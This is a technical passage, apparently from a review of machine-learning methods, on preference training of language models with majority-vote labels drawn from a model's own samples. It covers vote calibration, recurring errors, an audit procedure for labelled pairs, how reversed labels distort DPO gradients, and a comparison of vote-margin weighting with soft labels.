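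Vote shares are reasonably well calibrated on some tasks with short answers. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) lists calibration among the main advantages of self-consistency, with results on MATH and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) drew 64 samples per problem from two models on a large set of competition mathematics and found that larger majorities were more often right. They also found that at least one of the 64 samples was right much more often than the majority was. The right answer was therefore often among the responses that lost the vote, where a pairing rule could reject it.

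Whether the vote share overstates or understates accuracy depends on the task. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) reports that the vote share in panels of language-model agents tended to understate accuracy on TriviaQA and GSM8K but to overstate it on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The pattern also changed with how the agents communicated. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the proportion of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply on harder benchmarks.

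On the hardest questions, agreement among samples can be almost unrelated to accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* groups the GPQA Diamond questions by the share of 64 samples that gave the most common answer.

| Vote share of the leading answer | Qwen2.5-7B: leading answer right | Llama 3 8B: leading answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% of 56 questions | 30.4% of 79 questions |
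| 50% to 75% | 27.7% of 83 questions | 33.3% of 84 questions |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% of 59 questions | 28.6% of 35 questions |

For Qwen, only the labels with the strongest majorities are noticeably more accurate, and they are still wrong almost half the time. For Llama, the differences in accuracy between levels of agreement are within the noise, so a stricter agreement threshold would discard questions without improving the labels. Llama does little better than chance on these questions, so it is poorly suited to labelling its own data.

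A more capable model does not necessarily have better-calibrated votes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 students had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question. The rank correlation between vote share and whether the majority answer was correct was 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME problems and 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond. The difference makes sense because GPQA questions have only three wrong options, so two mistaken samples can easily agree.

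The largest model, GPT-4.1, had the highest agreement among its samples but gained no accuracy. In 77% of its GPQA runs, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those runs. The corresponding error rate was 28% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it was prompted to reason step by step. If GPT-4.1 labelled its own pairs on such questions, close to half of the pairs with the highest agreement would be mislabelled.

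### Errors that repeat

A fresh set of samples would expose any of these confident errors that were accidents of sampling. To check, Ding compared results from students who had run the same questions with their own prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave a confident wrong answer in every student's run. Some of these questions may have a faulty answer key, but faulty keys can't easily explain most of the pattern.

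Part of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions and sampled again, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. A vote over letters can be nearly unanimous because the model tends to pick a particular letter. Shuffling the options between samples would turn some of this false agreement into visible disagreement without requiring more samples.

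Other models share some of the errors, so agreement from a second model is weaker evidence than it looks. On 15 of the questions, GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, and on ten of these they chose the same wrong option, about twice as many as chance would predict. Tan and colleagues found that Llama seldom repeated Qwen's consistent errors, but they counted shared errors among all the questions that Qwen got wrong, including those that Llama got right.

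More recent models also repeat their errors. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered financial questions correctly about 90% of the time. Of their errors, 60% recurred in at least 80% of rewordings of the question. Faulty labels become rarer as accuracy rises, but a vote would not catch most of those that remain.

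Errors can also follow a common pattern across prompts, and this may matter more than how many there are. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied reinforcement learning with majority-vote rewards. Each training step sums the updates from a batch of prompts, so errors peculiar to single prompts tend to cancel, while errors with a common pattern accumulate. Flipping up to 30% of the correct rewards at random left the overall direction of training intact, but the direction changed when the same fraction was flipped by a shared rule that penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones.

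In Wilson and colleagues' tests on mathematics problems, majority-vote errors cancelled out about as well as random ones, whereas rewards from a learned reward model measurably skewed training. This also favours votes, but the experiments did not use DPO, and training on correct answers still gave better final results. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail where the same misconception affects many prompts.

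### Auditing a set of pairs

Published calibration results range from good to useless, so anyone who trains on self-generated labels needs to measure calibration on their own labels. A small labelled sample is enough for a first estimate.

1. Draw about 200 pairs at random from those ready for training, with the number of samples, temperature and threshold already fixed.
2. Find the correct answer to each prompt without relying on the model, from an answer key, a calculation or a person.
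3. Count the pairs that are correctly ordered, reversed, both wrong and both right.
4. Group the pairs by the vote share of the chosen answer, and plot the percentage of chosen answers that are right in each group.
5. For each wrong label, draw another 100 samples. If the right answer now wins, sampling variation was probably to blame. If the same wrong answer wins, the population majority is probably wrong.
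6. Read the faulty pairs side by side and look for a common topic, length, format or option letter.

If 20 of the 200 pairs are reversed, the true rate is probably between 7% and 15%, which is precise enough for most decisions. The plot needs more data, because a group of 40 pairs gives an accuracy only to within about 15 points either way. Three or four wide groups are therefore better than ten narrow ones. If few pairs have very strong votes, labelling extra ones is worthwhile, since they will have the most influence under any weighting by agreement. The overall rates must then count each group in proportion to its true size.

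Calibrated vote shares lie on the diagonal of the plot, where a share of 75% means 75% of the answers are right. A curve that rises but sits off the diagonal is still useful, because the measured accuracies can replace the raw shares. A flat curve, like Llama's on GPQA Diamond, means neither a stricter threshold nor a weight based on votes can separate good pairs from bad ones. The additional samples in step 5 show whether a larger k would help. If most wrong labels remain after adding them, the fix has to come from outside the model, such as a verifier or human labels on the affected topics.

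Checking final answers does not catch poor reasoning, so someone should also read 20 or 30 of the correctly ordered pairs in full. The audit can use the labelled problems that many projects already keep for choosing a threshold, such as the 800 that Prasad and colleagues held out. Each round of training changes the model's answers and its level of agreement, so the curve from one round may not hold for the next.

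## What a wrong label does to direct preference optimisation

An audit shows how many pairs are faulty, but the damage depends on how much influence DPO gives each one. That influence changes during training and is greatest for pairs that contradict what the model has learned so far, which often include mislabelled pairs. A reversed pair therefore does not simply cancel out a correct one.

### How hard each pair pulls

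Training adjusts the model in small steps, each of which moves against the gradient of the loss. For a single pair the loss is −log σ(βg). The derivative of −log σ(z) is −(1 − σ(z)), so the gradient is

−β(1 − σ(βg))∇g, where ∇g = ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)

The reference model is frozen, so it does not appear in ∇g. A gradient descent step on the loss pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor 1 − σ(βg), which we can call the pair's pull, determines how strongly the pair does this. It equals the probability that the model in training assigns to the opposite label.

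| βg | Loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When the labels are correct, this weighting is useful because it concentrates training on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without it could make the model degenerate.

When a wrong label reverses a pair, the same factor gives that pair more weight as the model learns to favour right answers. All pairs start with a weight of 0.5. Suppose the correct pairs teach the model to favour right answers in general, so that βg rises to 2 for correct pairs and falls to −2 for reversed pairs. Each reversed pair now has 7.4 times the weight of each correct one. If 12% of the pairs are reversed, the two groups have equal total weight and the model stops improving. The weight of a reversed pair fades only when the model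 has learned to prefer the wrong response.

### Why certain labels lead to overfitting

The loss for a single pair has no minimum, because a larger margin always lowers it. The loss is 0.13 at βg = 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0025 at 6. If nothing else constrained g, each further unit of βg would take about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. The final margin therefore depends on the learning rate and the length of training, not on the strength of the evidence for the label.

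Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, described a case in which the penalty that should keep the model close to its reference fails. If people always prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model can match that preference only with an infinite difference in reward. The best model then gives the other response zero probability however high β is set, even though raising β is the usual way to hold the model near its reference.

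Small datasets create the same problem when real preferences are mixed. If people prefer the first response 80% of the time, there is a 51% chance that three comparisons will all favour it, making the preference look certain. A single comparison always makes the preference look certain, and a vote among samples gives DPO only one label per pair.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that standard RLHF is less affected by this because its reward model tends to underfit such data, which keeps the rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the DPO loss with a squared one, usually written (βg − 1/2)². This loss is lowest at βg = 1/2 and rises beyond it, so the target is finite even for a label that looks certain.

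IPO gives a reversed pair a target of the same size as a correct pair's, but in the wrong direction. The target limits how far the pair can move the model, whether or not the label is correct. Under IPO, the weight on the pair's gradient also keeps growing with distance from the target, whereas under DPO it levels off at 1.

### When random reversals average out

The outlook is better if the model can't fit each pair separately. Suppose that a random fraction ε of the labels point the wrong way, and that the model has to give every pair the same margin. Writing z for βg, the average loss is

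−(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z)

Its derivative is σ(z) − (1 − ε), which is zero when σ(z) = 1 − ε. The best margin is therefore

βg = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

This gives 2.20 with 10% of the labels reversed, 1.39 with 20% and 0.41 with 40%. At 50% it is zero and the model learns nothing. At 12% it is 2, the value at which the correct and reversed pairs balanced each other in the earlier example.

If fewer than half of the labels are reversed, the model still learns the right order, but with a smaller margin. Even this smaller margin can change its behaviour a great deal. For example, when β = 0.1 and βg = 0.41, g is 4.1, which multiplies the odds of the right response over the wrong one by about 58.

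### Why self-generated errors persist

Self-generated labels rarely meet these conditions. A vote gives each pair one label, which is reused on every pass over the data, so training never includes the opposite label that would limit the margin. Language models can also distinguish prompts well enough to fit many pairs individually. With 20% of the labels reversed, a shared margin of 1.39 leaves an average loss of 0.50. Memorising each label, right or wrong, can bring the loss close to zero, so training for longer favours memorisation.

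The errors also cluster on particular prompts. If five of the eight samples for the pens problem had given the answer $36, pairing every majority response with every dissenting one would have produced 15 pairs that all repeat the same mistake. An overall error rate of 20% can mean that every label is wrong for a fifth of the prompts, and ε is 1 for those prompts.

The formula does not cover pairs with two wrong answers, since neither order is right. Training on such a pair raises the probability of one wrong answer relative to the other, and if the prompt supplies only one pair, nothing else on that prompt counteracts this effect.

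If majority-vote errors cancel out across prompts in DPO as they did in Wilson and colleagues' reinforcement-learning tests, a fair number of wrong labels may do little harm to the model's general behaviour. Its answers would still get worse on the affected prompts and on new ones that tend to produce the same mistake.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO can also make the chosen response less probable, even when the label is right. The loss depends only on the margin, which grows whenever the rejected response loses more log-probability than the chosen one. If the chosen response falls from −40 to −43 and the rejected one from −38 to −45, the margin g is 4. The margin, and therefore the loss, would be the same if the chosen response gained 3 and the rejected one lost 1.

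The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse than either member of the pair. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. In its example from safety training, models trained to refuse unsafe prompts sometimes moved probability away from the preferred responses and towards responses with the opposite meaning. The problem was worst when the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected responses were similar. Filtering out the most similar pairs prevented the failure.

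Pairs of sampled solutions are probably at risk, because two solutions to the same problem can match line for line until a mistake appears in one. Training then raises the probability of much of the same text in one response and lowers it in the other.

A common remedy is to add a likelihood term, −α log π(y⁺|x), where α sets its strength. This term falls only if the chosen response becomes more probable. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), DPO with such a supervised term has a guarantee against over-optimisation, in which a model scores better on its training objective while its real quality falls.

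The likelihood term makes correct labels more important, though. When both answers in a pair are wrong, plain DPO may lower the probability of both, which does no harm and could help. With the added term, the model also learns to imitate the chosen wrong answer. The term has no factor that shrinks as the margin grows, so it keeps raising the chosen answer's probability after the model has learned the pair's order.

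### Experiments with random flips

The simplest way to measure the damage is to flip correct labels on purpose. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) trained GPT-2 large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews and supplied clean labels for 10,000 training pairs, and the researchers flipped each label with 40% probability. The average score was 0.99 throughout training with clean labels, but with the partly flipped labels it was 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400, and 0.88 from step 600 to the end at step 1,000.

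A score of 0.88 is further from 0.99 than it may sound. Individual reviews had a standard deviation of 0.32, which is what one would expect if about 12% scored near zero and the rest near one. The model had mostly learned the task but apparently still wrote a clearly negative review about one time in eight. Training covered the data only 1.6 times, so the model had little opportunity to memorise individual labels.

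In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) prove that plain DPO trained with some labels flipped at random keeps its error rate on new pairs near zero for noise rates up to almost 50%, provided that the model's representations of the two kinds of example are well separated and there are enough pairs. Where separation is poor, the number of pairs required grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the noise rate. That is 2.8 times as many as with clean labels at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%. The proof covers training that stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, before the model has fitted the labels closely.

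They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on two datasets of statements, each about one behaviour, such as a willingness to remove safety precautions. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in five-point steps, trained for two passes over the data, and averaged ten runs at each level. On the behaviour with well-separated representations, accuracy on held-out examples changed little until the noise rate was fairly high. On the less separated one, accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly towards 50%. IPO and a third method, SLiC, showed the same pattern, so it isn't specific to DPO's loss.

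The effect of noise also depended on the model. The instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model had the best-separated representations and tolerated noise best, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worst on both counts. A weak model that labels its own data may therefore produce more wrong labels and also tolerate them less well. The supervised training before DPO can matter too. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that low-quality text at that stage reduced the reward that DPO achieved, even with the preference pairs unchanged.

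### Noisy judges and late decline

Random flips don't closely resemble a model's own errors, which tend to be systematic. *Region-Normalized DPO for Medical Image Segmentation under Noisy Judges* (Kalisch, Seibold and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. It used DPO to improve models that outline organs in chest X-rays and heart scans. The model generated 32 outlines for each image, and a judge ranked them by their overlap with its own prediction. The judge was a second model trained on very few labelled images, three X-rays in the weakest case, so its mistakes followed patterns.

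The scores below measure overlap with the true outline, where 1 is perfect. Each is an average over three runs with different labelled images. Before DPO, the models scored 0.558 on X-rays and 0.573 on heart scans. Each pair consisted of the judge's top choice as the preferred outline and a random lower-ranked one as the rejected outline.

| Images and judge | Reversed pairs | Best checkpoint | End of run |
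|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, weak judge | 11% | 0.604 | 0.565 |
| X-rays, stronger judge | 7% | 0.696 | 0.679 |
| X-rays, perfect judge | 0% | 0.771 | 0.758 |
| Heart scans, weak judge | 33% | 0.601 | 0.482 |
| Heart scans, stronger judge | 13% | 0.716 | 0.695 |
| Heart scans, perfect judge | 0% | 0.728 | 0.731 |

Models trained with weak judges improved at first and then lost most or all of the gain. On heart scans, the model ended well below its starting point. The best-checkpoint scores come from test images and the end-of-run scores from validation images, so the difference between them only roughly measures the decline. But that difference is close to zero with a perfect judge, which suggests that the wrong labels are the main cause of the decline.

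The proportion of reversed pairs does not fully predict the damage. The weak X-ray judge reversed slightly fewer pairs than the stronger heart-scan judge, yet the decline with the X-ray judge was about twice as large. When the X-ray judge's top choice was worse than the model's current outline, the gap tended to be larger than with the heart-scan judge.

Kalisch and colleagues also tracked the total influence of the reversed pairs, weighting each by how wrong it was. On X-rays with the weak judge, this total rose steadily during training. The model kept generating new outlines, so the increase can't have come from memorising a fixed set of pairs. Systematic errors can evidently accumulate even when every pair is new.

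The rule for choosing pairs made a large difference in the same setting.

| Preferred outline | Rejected outline | Best checkpoint | End of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | Model's current prediction | 0.599 | 0.503 |
| Top-ranked | Random lower-ranked | 0.604 | 0.565 |
| Top-ranked | First one below by a set margin | 0.604 | 0.582 |
| Random | Random lower-ranked | 0.608 | 0.594 |

All four rules reached almost the same peak, so the difference would not have shown up in a short run. The last three are too close to rank with confidence from three runs, but always preferring the judge's favourite seems risky when the judge is weak. Choosing that favourite from 32 outlines also gave a lower final score than choosing it from eight, 0.565 against 0.594. Random selection is not a general solution, because with the stronger judge on heart scans it ended at 0.595, against 0.695 for pairing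 the top-ranked outline with a random lower-ranked one.

To build a judge closer to a vote among peer samples, Kalisch and colleagues trained five models on the same labelled X-rays and ranked each outline by its average agreement with the models' predictions. With this judge, DPO peaked at 0.615 and ended at 0.591, a smaller decline than with the single weak judge. IPO also reduced the decline with weak judges, finishing at 0.588 on X-rays and 0.517 on heart scans, though the heart-scan score was still below its starting point.

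Systematic label errors also cause problems in language models. In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on data in which 30% of the pairs favoured the longer response because of its length. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's responses to those of a supervised baseline in only 36% of comparisons. The study did not include a run with clean labels, so we cannot tell how much of the deficit came from the bias.

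### The case for leaving DPO uncorrected

Chowdhury and colleagues prove robustness to mislabelled data for a version of the DPO loss corrected for a known rate of random flips. The experiments supporting that corrected loss also show plain DPO losing quality at 40% noise. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless cite this work for the claim that DPO is provably robust to mislabelled data, and they chose DPO for self-generated labels on translation and summarisation partly because of that claim.

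Im and Li's proof applies to plain DPO, but it assumes that errors are independent of the content. Majority votes violate this assumption whenever a model consistently makes the same mistake. Im and Li expect the risk to be higher when wrong labels are arranged in the worst possible way, and errors concentrated on one type of problem are closer to that case than random flips.

As a check on their method, Jiang and colleagues also reversed every pair and trained again. The resulting models nearly always did worse than the untrained model. The effect of DPO thus depends on the labels, and the original pairs produced gains mainly because most of their labels were right.

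The evidence better supports the more modest claim that plain DPO can tolerate many wrong labels when most are right and training is short. Training on Kulkarni's unweighted pairs raised accuracy on product attributes by more than ten points, and the unweighted votes that Samanta and colleagues tested usually helped too. Neither result shows that the wrong labels were harmless, since cleaner labels might have produced larger gains.

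Anyone using DPO without a correction should therefore evaluate several checkpoints on problems with known answers, because the best one may come well before the end of training. The audited training pairs are a second check. If βg stays negative on the reversed pairs, the model's general preference for right answers still outweighs the wrong labels. If βg turns positive on those pairs and keeps rising, the model is learning the errors, and an earlier checkpoint will probably be better.

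## Weighting each pair by its vote margin

The votes that determine which response is chosen can also determine the pair's weight in training. In ScPO, Prasad and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by its vote margin, so a close vote changes the model less than a clear one. The same votes can instead supply a soft label. Weighting and soft labels can have exactly the same effect at the start of training, but they lead to different results if training continues long enough.

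### The ScPO loss

For a prompt with k samples, the pair weight is

w = (V(y⁺) − V(y⁻)) / k

and the loss for the pair is

−w log σ(βg) − (αw / |y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x)

The first term is the DPO loss multiplied by w. The second is a likelihood term, which keeps the chosen response from becoming less probable as its margin over the rejected response grows. It is divided by |y⁺|, the length of the chosen response in tokens (word fragments), so that long solutions do not outweigh short ones. Prasad and colleagues set β to 0.5 and α to 1. If the model gives a chosen response of 200 tokens a log-probability of −60, the likelihood term is 0.3w, compared with 0.69w for the DPO term at the first step.

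Because w multiplies the likelihood term too, a close vote also limits the harm that this term does when the chosen answer is wrong.

With k = 8, a pair with 5 votes against 1 has a weight of 0.5, as on the pens problem. A pair with 4 votes against 1 has a weight of 0.375, and one with 4 against 3 has a weight of 0.125. At the same reward margin, the 5-to-1 pair therefore has four times as much effect on the update as the 4-to-3 pair.

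ScPO's own rule rarely produces a pair as close as 4 to 3, because the eighth response would normally give a third, rarer answer, and ScPO would reject that one. A 4-to-3 pair arises if the eighth response has no readable answer and the program drops it, or if the rule is changed to reject the runner-up. With eight readable responses and a threshold of four votes, the only possible weights are 0, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5, 0.625 and 0.75. A 4-to-4 tie has weight 0, and the other weights differ by at most a factor of three.

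Pairs that use the extra high-temperature samples are an exception. If only the original eight responses vote and all eight agree, a rejected response from the extra samples has no votes, so the pair gets the maximum weight of 1, even though a unanimous vote can be wrong.

### What the weight estimates

If vote shares are calibrated, w estimates the probability that a pair with a given vote is correctly ordered minus the probability that it is reversed. For a 5-to-1 pair, these probabilities are 5/8 and 1/8, so the weight is 0.5.

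When vote shares are not calibrated, the share of pairs ordered correctly minus the share reversed, as measured in an audit, can replace the vote margin. If 45% of audited 5-to-1 pairs are ordered correctly and 15% are reversed, a weight of 0.3 suits them better than their vote margin of 0.5.

Weighting helps to the extent that wrong labels come from close votes. Suppose that half the pairs have a weight of 0.5 and 10% of them are reversed, while the other half have a weight of 0.125 and 40% are reversed. Overall, 25% of the labels are reversed, so without weights, a model that must give every pair the same margin does best at βg = 1.10. With weights, the reversed pairs make up 16% of the total weight, and the best margin rises to 1.66. If both halves had the same share of reversed pairs, the weights would leave the best margin unchanged and would only reduce the influence of half the data.

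Weighting reduces only the errors due to sampling variation. If a problem has two possible answers and the model gives the right one in 60% of its samples, a vote among nine samples is wrong 27% of the time. The wrong votes tend to be narrow, so they hold only 18% of the total weight. Without weighting, each vote would need about 19 samples to bring the share of wrong labels down to 18%.

If the model is right in only 40% of its samples, the same effect gives wrong labels more influence: they make up 73% of the pairs but 82% of the weight. Like drawing more samples, weighting by vote margin strengthens the population majority whether it is right or wrong. If the model is right in 60% of its samples on 80% of the training prompts, and in 40% on the rest, weighting reduces the overall share of wrong labels from 36% of the pairs to 31% of the weight.

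### A soft label from the same votes

A soft label can compare the chosen answer's votes with the rejected answer's and ignore the rest:

p = V(y⁺) / (V(y⁺) + V(y⁻))

The loss is then −p log σ(βg) − (1 − p) log σ(−βg). This has the same form as the average loss when a fraction 1 − p of the labels are reversed. Its derivative with respect to βg is σ(βg) − p, so its gradient is β(σ(βg) − p)∇g.

At the start of training g is 0 and σ(βg) is 1/2, so the gradient is −(β/2)(2p − 1)∇g. A weighted DPO loss has the gradient −(β/2)w∇g at the same point. The two losses therefore give the same first step if w = 2p − 1.

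ScPO's weight is slightly different. Since 2p − 1 equals (V(y⁺) − V(y⁻)) / (V(y⁺) + V(y⁻)),

w = (2p − 1) × (V(y⁺) + V(y⁻)) / k

The extra factor is the share of samples that give either of the two answers. If the votes are calibrated, this share is the probability that one of the two answers is correct.

| | 5 against 1 | 4 against 1 | 4 against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label p | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
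| 2p − 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Share of samples holding the two answers | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| ScPO weight w | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| βg at which the soft-label loss is lowest | 1.61 | 1.39 | 0.29 |

The extra factor matters most when the votes are scattered. If eight samples give one answer twice and six other answers once each, a pair with 2 votes against 1 has a soft label of 0.67, the same as a pair with 4 votes against 2 when the samples split 4, 2 and 2. The pair from the scattered vote is much more likely to contain two wrong answers, and ScPO gives it a weight of 0.125, compared with 0.25 for the other pair.

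A soft label made from raw counts also reaches 1 whenever the rejected answer has no votes, however few votes the chosen answer has. *VPO*, which builds soft labels from people's votes, avoids this by adding a constant c to both counts:

p = (V(y⁺) + c) / (V(y⁺) + V(y⁻) + 2c)

This is the average of the plausible values of p after seeing the votes, given a prior symmetric around one half. With c = 1, the 5-to-1 pair gets 0.75, the 4-to-3 pair gets 0.56, and an 8-to-0 pair gets 0.90. A larger c moves every label closer to one half. With human votes, the formula estimates the proportion of people who prefer one response, whereas with a model's samples it estimates how often the model gives one answer rather than the other. Smoothing therefore corrects for small counts but not for a mistake the samples share.

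### Where the two methods diverge

The soft-label gradient is zero when σ(βg) = p, which happens at

βg = ln(p / (1 − p))

For unsmoothed counts, this is the logarithm of V(y⁺)/V(y⁻), which is 0.29 for a vote of 4 to 3. If the margin grows beyond this value, the gradient changes sign and training reduces the margin.

Multiplying a pair's DPO loss by a positive weight does not give the loss a minimum. With a weight of 0.125, a 4-to-3 pair widens the implicit reward gap between its two responses more slowly than an unweighted pair would, but the loss still favours widening it without limit.

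The table compares the pull of a soft label p with that of a weight of 2p − 1. This weight makes the two pulls equal at βg = 0. A negative number means training reduces the margin.

| βg | Soft label, 5 to 1 | Weight, 5 to 1 | Soft label, 4 to 3 | Weight, 4 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.08 | −0.31 | 0.02 |
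| 4 | −0.15 | 0.01 | −0.41 | 0.00 |

A weight changes how much a pair counts, but only a soft label allows for the possibility that the chosen response is not the better one. *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about a DPO loss that gives less weight to pairs with uncertain reasoning. If the weights are independent of the labels, training estimates the same preference probability as it would without them. When a pair has only one label, that probability is 1. Vote margins are not fully independent of the labels, because the same votes set both the weight and the label, so weighting by margin can amplify a wrong population majority.

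When the model already prefers the rejected response, a soft label can have a stronger effect than a weight. At βg = −2, a soft label from a 4-to-3 vote produces a gradient more than three times as large as the matching weight does, because the weight limits the pair's influence at every margin. If the pair's label is reversed, the soft label therefore does more to undo what the model has learned from other pairs, although this effect stops once the two responses are nearly balanced.

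Vote-margin weighting and soft labels can be combined by multiplying the soft-label loss by the share of samples that give either of the two answers. The first gradient step then equals that of ScPO's DPO term, and the reward margin has a finite target. The likelihood term would need separate treatment, since it raises the probability of the chosen response whatever the margin.

### Whether weights fade during training

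A weight may also lose its effect over long training. If the model can fit a pair separately from the others, the pair's margin z = βg grows at a rate proportional to w(1 − σ(z)). In suitable units of time t, the solution is e^z + z = 1 + wt. The table gives the margins for weights of 0.5 and 0.125.

| Time | βg with w = 0.5 | βg with w = 0.125 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 3.8 |
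| 10 | 1.50 | 0.54 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 3.85 | 2.41 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 8.52 | 7.13 | 1.2 |

Early in training, the margins differ by nearly the same factor as the weights. Later, both margins keep growing, and the difference between them settles at ln 4, about 1.4. By the last row, the model gives a probability above 99.9% to both labels, including the one from the close vote. The two soft labels would have held the margins at 1.61 and 0.29.

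In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found a similar pattern when they weighted training examples for a range of neural networks. The weights influenced the networks early in training, but the effect diminished with more passes through the data as long as the network could fit every training label. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameter values, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not.

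The relevant theory covers logistic losses, including the DPO loss. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) summarises the main result for linear models. When the data are separable, the parameters grow without limit, and their direction approaches the one that maximises the margin of the examples closest to the boundary. That direction depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extend the analysis to deep networks.

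Weights also appear to affect larger models less than smaller ones, according to an earlier finding cited in *Thumb on the Scale* (2025). Language models are very large, and preference datasets are often small enough for them to memorise.

In practice, training may stop long before the weights become irrelevant. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) points out that the tendency towards the largest margin appears very late, and that even linear models approach that margin exponentially slowly. Weights can therefore be useful in a short run even if they would not affect the result of training indefinitely.

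ScPO falls between these cases. Prasad and colleagues trained for ten passes over the pairs, long enough that the model could have memorised them. For mathematics, they kept the checkpoint that did best on held-out problems, which may have come from an early pass. Anyone using the method can check whether the weights' effect is fading by tracking the average βg separately for close and clear votes. If both averages are large and the gap between them has stopped growing, the weights no longer have much effect.

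### Soft labels compared with hard ones

In theory a soft label has the advantage of a finite target, but experiments have given mixed results on whether it produces a better model. *VPO* reports favourable evidence from Reddit comments, using upvotes as votes. Plain DPO made Meta's LLaMA 7B worse, as it won only 42.1% of comparisons with the model from before preference training. Soft labels raised this to 51.8%. Plain DPO did not make the smaller Pythia 2.8B worse, and soft labels barely changed its win rate, from 52.9% to 53.4%. During LLaMA's training, the margins kept growing with DPO but levelled off with soft labels.

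*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* reports the opposite for some tasks. Google's PaLM 2-L supplied the soft labels by judging pairs of responses and giving a probability for each preference. The experiments compared three losses on a dataset of everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a film. Plans from the model trained with plain DPO beat PaLM 2-L's own plans in 83.2% of comparisons. The win rate was 76.0% with a soft-label loss of the kind described above, and 85.5% with a third loss, which multiplies the margin by 2p − 1 inside the logistic function.

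That third loss, −log σ(β(2p − 1)g), behaves much like a weight of 2p − 1. Its first step is the same, and it has no finite target unless p is exactly one half. Yet the model trained with ordinary soft labels was the best on average at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer. The paper's explanation is that matching preference probabilities is a different goal from writing the best response. When a label is close to one half, the soft-label loss trains the model to keep the two responses balanced, even if it should produce neither.

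This objection is weaker for mathematical answers because two different final answers cannot both be right, whereas two plans can be equally good. A close vote therefore indicates doubt about which answer is correct, and it is reasonable to keep the model near its original odds.

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) compared soft and hard labels in a more controlled setting. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement to label pairs of dialogue responses, then trained a smaller reward model on those labels. They used the smaller model's probabilities as soft labels for DPO on Pythia 2.8B, a method they call DP3O. The loss can also mix the soft label with the original hard one.

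| Labels | DPO average win rate | DP3O average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| 30% flipped at random | 49.1% | 59.6% |
| 45% flipped at random | 37.6% | 39.9% |

Every mixture that included some soft label did better than hard labels alone. The advantage was largest with 30% of the labels flipped and mostly disappeared at 45%, where the smaller reward model had little reliable information to learn from.

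In that comparison, the soft labels also reflect what the smaller reward model learned from all the other pairs, so the gain is not due to softness alone. In a further experiment, closer to self-generated labels, the model being trained wrote new responses over three rounds, and the same reward model labelled them in both versions. Using the reward model's probabilities gave a final win rate of 74.3%, against 72.7% for treating the response it rated higher as certainly better. With 2,500 test prompts, the standard error of that difference is around one point, so this is weak evidence for the soft labels.

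The accuracy and calibration of the probabilities also seemed to matter. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, soft labels from a reward model led to a win rate of 77.1%, compared with 70.4% for those from a language model prompted to act as judge. The reward model had a lower calibration error (0.24 against 0.46) and was also far more accurate (82% against 52%), so the test cannot separate the effects of calibration and accuracy.

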